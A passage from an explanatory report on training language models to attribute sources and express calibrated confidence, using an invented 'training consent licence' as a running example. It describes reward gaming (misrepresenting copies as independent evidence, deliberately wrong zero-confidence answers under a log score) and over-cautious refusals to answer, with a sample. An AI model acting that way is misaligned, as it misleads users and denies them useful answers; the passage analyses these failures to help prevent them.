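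L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

It is zero when the two sets match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's, and the second trains the student to give the same answer when a table is repeated.

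Suppose the teacher gives the government's version a probability of 70%. The student also gives it 70% when nothing is repeated, but drops to 40% when the rival table appears twice. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.184 = 0.147. If training raises the 40% to 65%, the loss falls to about 0.005.

The researchers trained the student on 1,500 pairs of tables attributed to newspapers and named people. They then tested it on different facts and on two new types of source, governments and social media users. The table gives results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs. The fine-tuned model also received a prompt telling it to consider credibility.

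| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government without repetition, before | Preference for government without repetition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first comparison, the method removed 79.2% of the repetition effect and kept 72.5% of the original preference. In the second, it removed 78.3% of the effect, and the preference for the government grew.

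The transfer to new types of source is encouraging, because a developer couldn't include every kind of publisher in the training data. But the repeated tables were identical, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the method works on more realistic conflicts. The student also learns the teacher's preferences, so if the teacher gives too much weight to a private body called a "registry", the student will too.

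### Remembering where a fact came from

Most language models learn from text with no record of its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that models can therefore distinguish between sources mainly by superficial features of style. A model might have learned that a certificate "ensures compliance" from a regulator or from the company selling it, and have no way to tell which.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this during training. They wrote 100,000 short documents about fictional people and gave each one an identifier. They trained a small model on the documents, then used examples from half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite the right identifier. They tested it on the other half, which it had been trained on but not taught to cite.

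When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could hardly cite documents it had not practised citing. When the identifier followed every sentence, 47.3% of the model's correct answers came with the right citation, but the repetition increased the training text by about 80%. Another version, which added less text, put the identifier only at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also gave reasonable results.

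Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from fictional biographies to Wikipedia, scientific papers and ordinary web pages. They generated extra training questions, some asking for facts from a named document and others asking which document a given fact came from. On models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this improved citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points over only adding an identifier to each document. Combining remembered citations with retrieved ones also made the models more robust to poor search results.

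Such a model could attribute "global standard" to the licence's website even when its search returned only copies. But Huang and colleagues used titles as identifiers, and had a language model write titles for web pages that lacked good ones. Titles describe a page's contents, so they may not give the publisher and date needed to judge a claim about status. Even a model that correctly remembers who made a claim may give that source too much weight.

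Knowing the country would also help, because a document can be binding in one country but not in another. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models on news articles that began with the source's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the models' preferences moved towards the right answer for each of two countries.

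When the prompt named the country, a 3-billion-parameter model trained without this information switched correctly on 21.4% of the pairs, and one trained with it did so on 24.1%. Neither could switch when the prompt left the country out, because the two questions in each pair were then identical. Naming the country in the prompt therefore made a much bigger difference than training with the information, and a chatbot can already find out the country by asking the user.

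### Rewarding honest confidence

Many developers now improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the rewards they receive. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a model that admits it doesn't know gets 0, just as it would for a confident mistake.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

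reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is called the Brier score.

To see why it encourages honesty, suppose that 20% of the documents that look like the invented licence are binding, and that the model cannot tell which. If it says each one is 90% likely to be binding, its average squared error is

0.2 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.65.

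If it says 20%, the error is

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16.

In general, when the true share is p, the average error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part comes from not knowing which documents are binding, and the model can reduce it only by finding more evidence. The second part is zero only when the model states the true share of documents that are binding.

The reward also has to favour the right answer. In this example, the average score for answering "binding" with 90% confidence is 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.45. The average is 0.04 for "binding" with 20% confidence and 0.64 for "not binding" with 80% confidence. The model therefore does best by choosing the likelier answer and reporting how confident it actually is.

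The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it lacks this property because its penalties have no upper limit. If it were added to the reward for correctness, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and stated 50% confidence would score an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions that each needed two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. A model that finds only the licence group's own pages is in roughly the same situation.

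The table compares the new reward with the usual one. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
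|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on questions like those in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other subjects, including mathematics and science, the error was still 0.21. The usual reward left a much larger error on those subjects, larger even than with no training. A model trained with the calibration reward on trivia could still be poorly calibrated when it judges licences, so a developer would probably need to include legal questions in the training.

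Calibration alone does not make a model useful, so the researchers also checked whether correct answers tended to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. On other subjects, the correct answer had the higher confidence in 68% of pairs after training with the calibration reward, and in 50%, no better than chance, after training with the usual reward. Despite this improvement, many weak claims would still be stated with more confidence than sound ones.

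*RL-ARC* (2026) refines the idea by considering the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This might suit legal questions, where a model can be sure of each fact about a licence but unsure whether those facts together create a duty.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning may be unnecessary when the right label is known in advance. A developer can then train directly on the scoring rule, which gives the same result with less random variation. If lawyers had already classified a set of documents as binding or non-binding, this would be the simpler way to train a model that only has to choose between those labels. A chatbot that searches and writes its own answer would still need a way to grade the whole answer.

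### Rewarding careful use of sources

One October 2026 project comes closer to that goal. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a small model to grade how well an answer uses its search results. The grader asks the following questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
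2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Do they come from at least two independent origins?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict between the sources?
5. If the sources agree, does the answer claim neither too much nor too little? If they conflict, does it explain which source holds which view?
6. If they conflict, does it weigh their authority, dates and consistency properly?

The score is the number of the failed question, or 7 if the answer passes them all.

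The researchers first examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had already passed a check for correctness. In 85 of them (33%), the citations came from too few independent origins. Another 32 ignored a conflict in the search results. An ordinary reward would have given all of these answers full marks.

They then used the grader to train Qwen3-8B on fixed sets of search results. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers to 512 questions, and the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers scoring at least 5 rose from 19% to 40%, though only 10% passed every question.

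This is a promising way to reduce overstatement, because it targets counting copies as confirmation. But it could reward overstatement when a licence is new. If every page about the licence comes from its six authors, an honest answer cannot pass the third question, so it can score at most 3 and earn a training reward, (score − 1) / 6, of at most 0.33. An answer that presented a blog's copy of the press release as independent support would earn more if the grader didn't notice that it was a copy.

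Zhao and colleagues recognise the problem and evaluate the model on such questions separately. A developer training a model on status claims could go further and give full marks to any answer that is as good as the available evidence allows, including one with a caveat that it rests on a single source.

The grader is also weakest at judging whether an answer claims too much or too little when the sources agree, which is the most important question on the list for self-declared documents. Overall, it matched the correct score for 84% of the test answers.

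### Developers' aims and models' behaviour

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for "appropriate skepticism" towards unreliable websites, and for Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when this puts it at odds with official bodies. Departing from the official view in this way makes sense for scientific facts, but a regulator's acceptance is what makes a standard officially recognised, whatever Claude thinks of the standard's quality.

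The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. They rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The reward that Damani and colleagues used produces the same order. If full confidence counts as 100%, hedging as 60%, and no answer as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, the five outcomes earn 1, 0.84, 0, −0.36 and −1.

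Both companies also tell their models to treat instructions in web pages as information, not commands. This protects against pages written to take control of the model, but does little about overstated claims of status. "AI companies must comply with this licence" is addressed to companies, so a model could follow its instruction to treat web content as information and still repeat the sentence as fact.

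These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Ashkinaze and colleagues tested how some earlier models did. GPT-5 kept a right answer 92% of the time after being told that a news site had reported a wrong one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 53% of the time. Across all 13 models, wrong answers moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of all trials) than towards it (21.3%).

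Doubt about the user's word does not fully explain why the models failed to give reliable sources more weight, because the results were similar in a follow-up that presented the claim to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini as text from a web search. All the models predate Anthropic's constitution, so the tests cannot show whether it has changed Claude's behaviour. The researchers tried only changes to the prompt, but they have released data that developers could use to train models to weigh sources by reliability.

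### Who writes the labels and who grades the answers

All these methods need someone to decide the right answer. This is easy for trivia, but deciding whether a document has legal force takes a lawyer, who can label it only for a particular party, place and date.

The labels also go out of date. The label "EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity" would have been right in September 2026 and wrong by late October. A model trained on that label might be more confidently wrong than one that had never seen it. It would be safer to train the model on dated sets of documents and reward it for reaching the conclusion they support. The model would then learn to look for a reference in the Official Journal instead of memorising whether one existed.

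The mix of training examples also affects calibration. A fair test of legal-force claims, like the one proposed earlier, would contain equal numbers of binding and non-binding documents. A model trained on that mix could learn that an unfamiliar document has a 50% chance of being binding. That estimate would be well calibrated in training, but far too high in use if only 5% of the documents people ask about were binding. Its average squared error would then be 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for an estimate of 5%.

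Graders can also introduce errors. In the EU AI Act challenge described earlier, the answer key required a clear "no" to a question that warranted some caution. A model trained with that key would learn to sound more certain than the law justifies. Human graders might also prefer confident wording, especially if they lack the legal knowledge to check it.

A grader that penalises only overstatement creates the opposite problem, because a model could avoid penalties by telling every user that the position is unclear and that they should consult a lawyer. A squared-error score discourages this, but only if the questions also cover documents that clearly bind and documents that clearly don't. In the earlier example, a model that always answered 20% would have an average squared error of 0.16, while one that reliably told the two kinds apart would get close to zero.

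### Three answers about the invented licence

Suppose the head of a small AI company asks whether the company has to obey the Open Training Consent Licence. The search has found the licence's website, the copied press release, a start-up that displays the seal, and a law firm's general note on private licences. An overstated answer might be:

> Yes. The Open Training Consent Licence is the global standard for AI training consent. AI companies must ask before training on a marked work and keep a public record of the reply. You can show that you comply by getting a certificate.

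An over-cautious answer might be:

> The legal status of AI training licences is complex and changing. Whether the Open Training Consent Licence applies to your company depends on many factors. I can't give legal advice, so I suggest consulting a qualified lawyer.

A calibrated answer would be more like this:

> Not in general. I found no law that requires AI companies to follow this licence, and no sign that a regulator or standards body has accepted it. The description "global standard" comes from its authors, and I found only two companies that use the licence. It could still matter if your company has agreed to its terms, or if you want to train on a work released under it and need the owner's permission. Whether you need permission depends on the country. Where are you based, and have you accepted these terms anywhere?

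In the calibrated answer, the model states the general rule firmly because the evidence for it is good, but is cautious about the company's own position, which depends on facts the model doesn't have. It also describes what the search found without claiming that nothing else exists.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to match an answer's wording to the model's confidence. The researchers had several language models estimate how much confidence various hedging phrases convey, then reworded answers with suitable phrases. The method could change "is binding" to "may be binding", but its rewording instructions forbid any change of meaning. It therefore couldn't add an explanation of when the licence would matter, which is the most useful part of the calibrated answer.

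A grader could score the three answers by estimating the probability that each one conveys for two claims. The first claim is that the law requires every AI company to follow the licence, which is false. The second is that the licence can bind a company that has accepted its terms, which is true. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Answer | Every company must follow it | It can bind a company that accepts it | Average squared error |
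|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 95% | 95% | 0.45 |
| Over-cautious | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 2% | 90% | 0.01 |

A fourth answer, "No, it's just a website and has no legal force", might convey a 2% probability for the first claim and 5% for the second. Its average error would be 0.45, the same as the overstated answer's. A grader that checked only the first claim would give it almost full marks.
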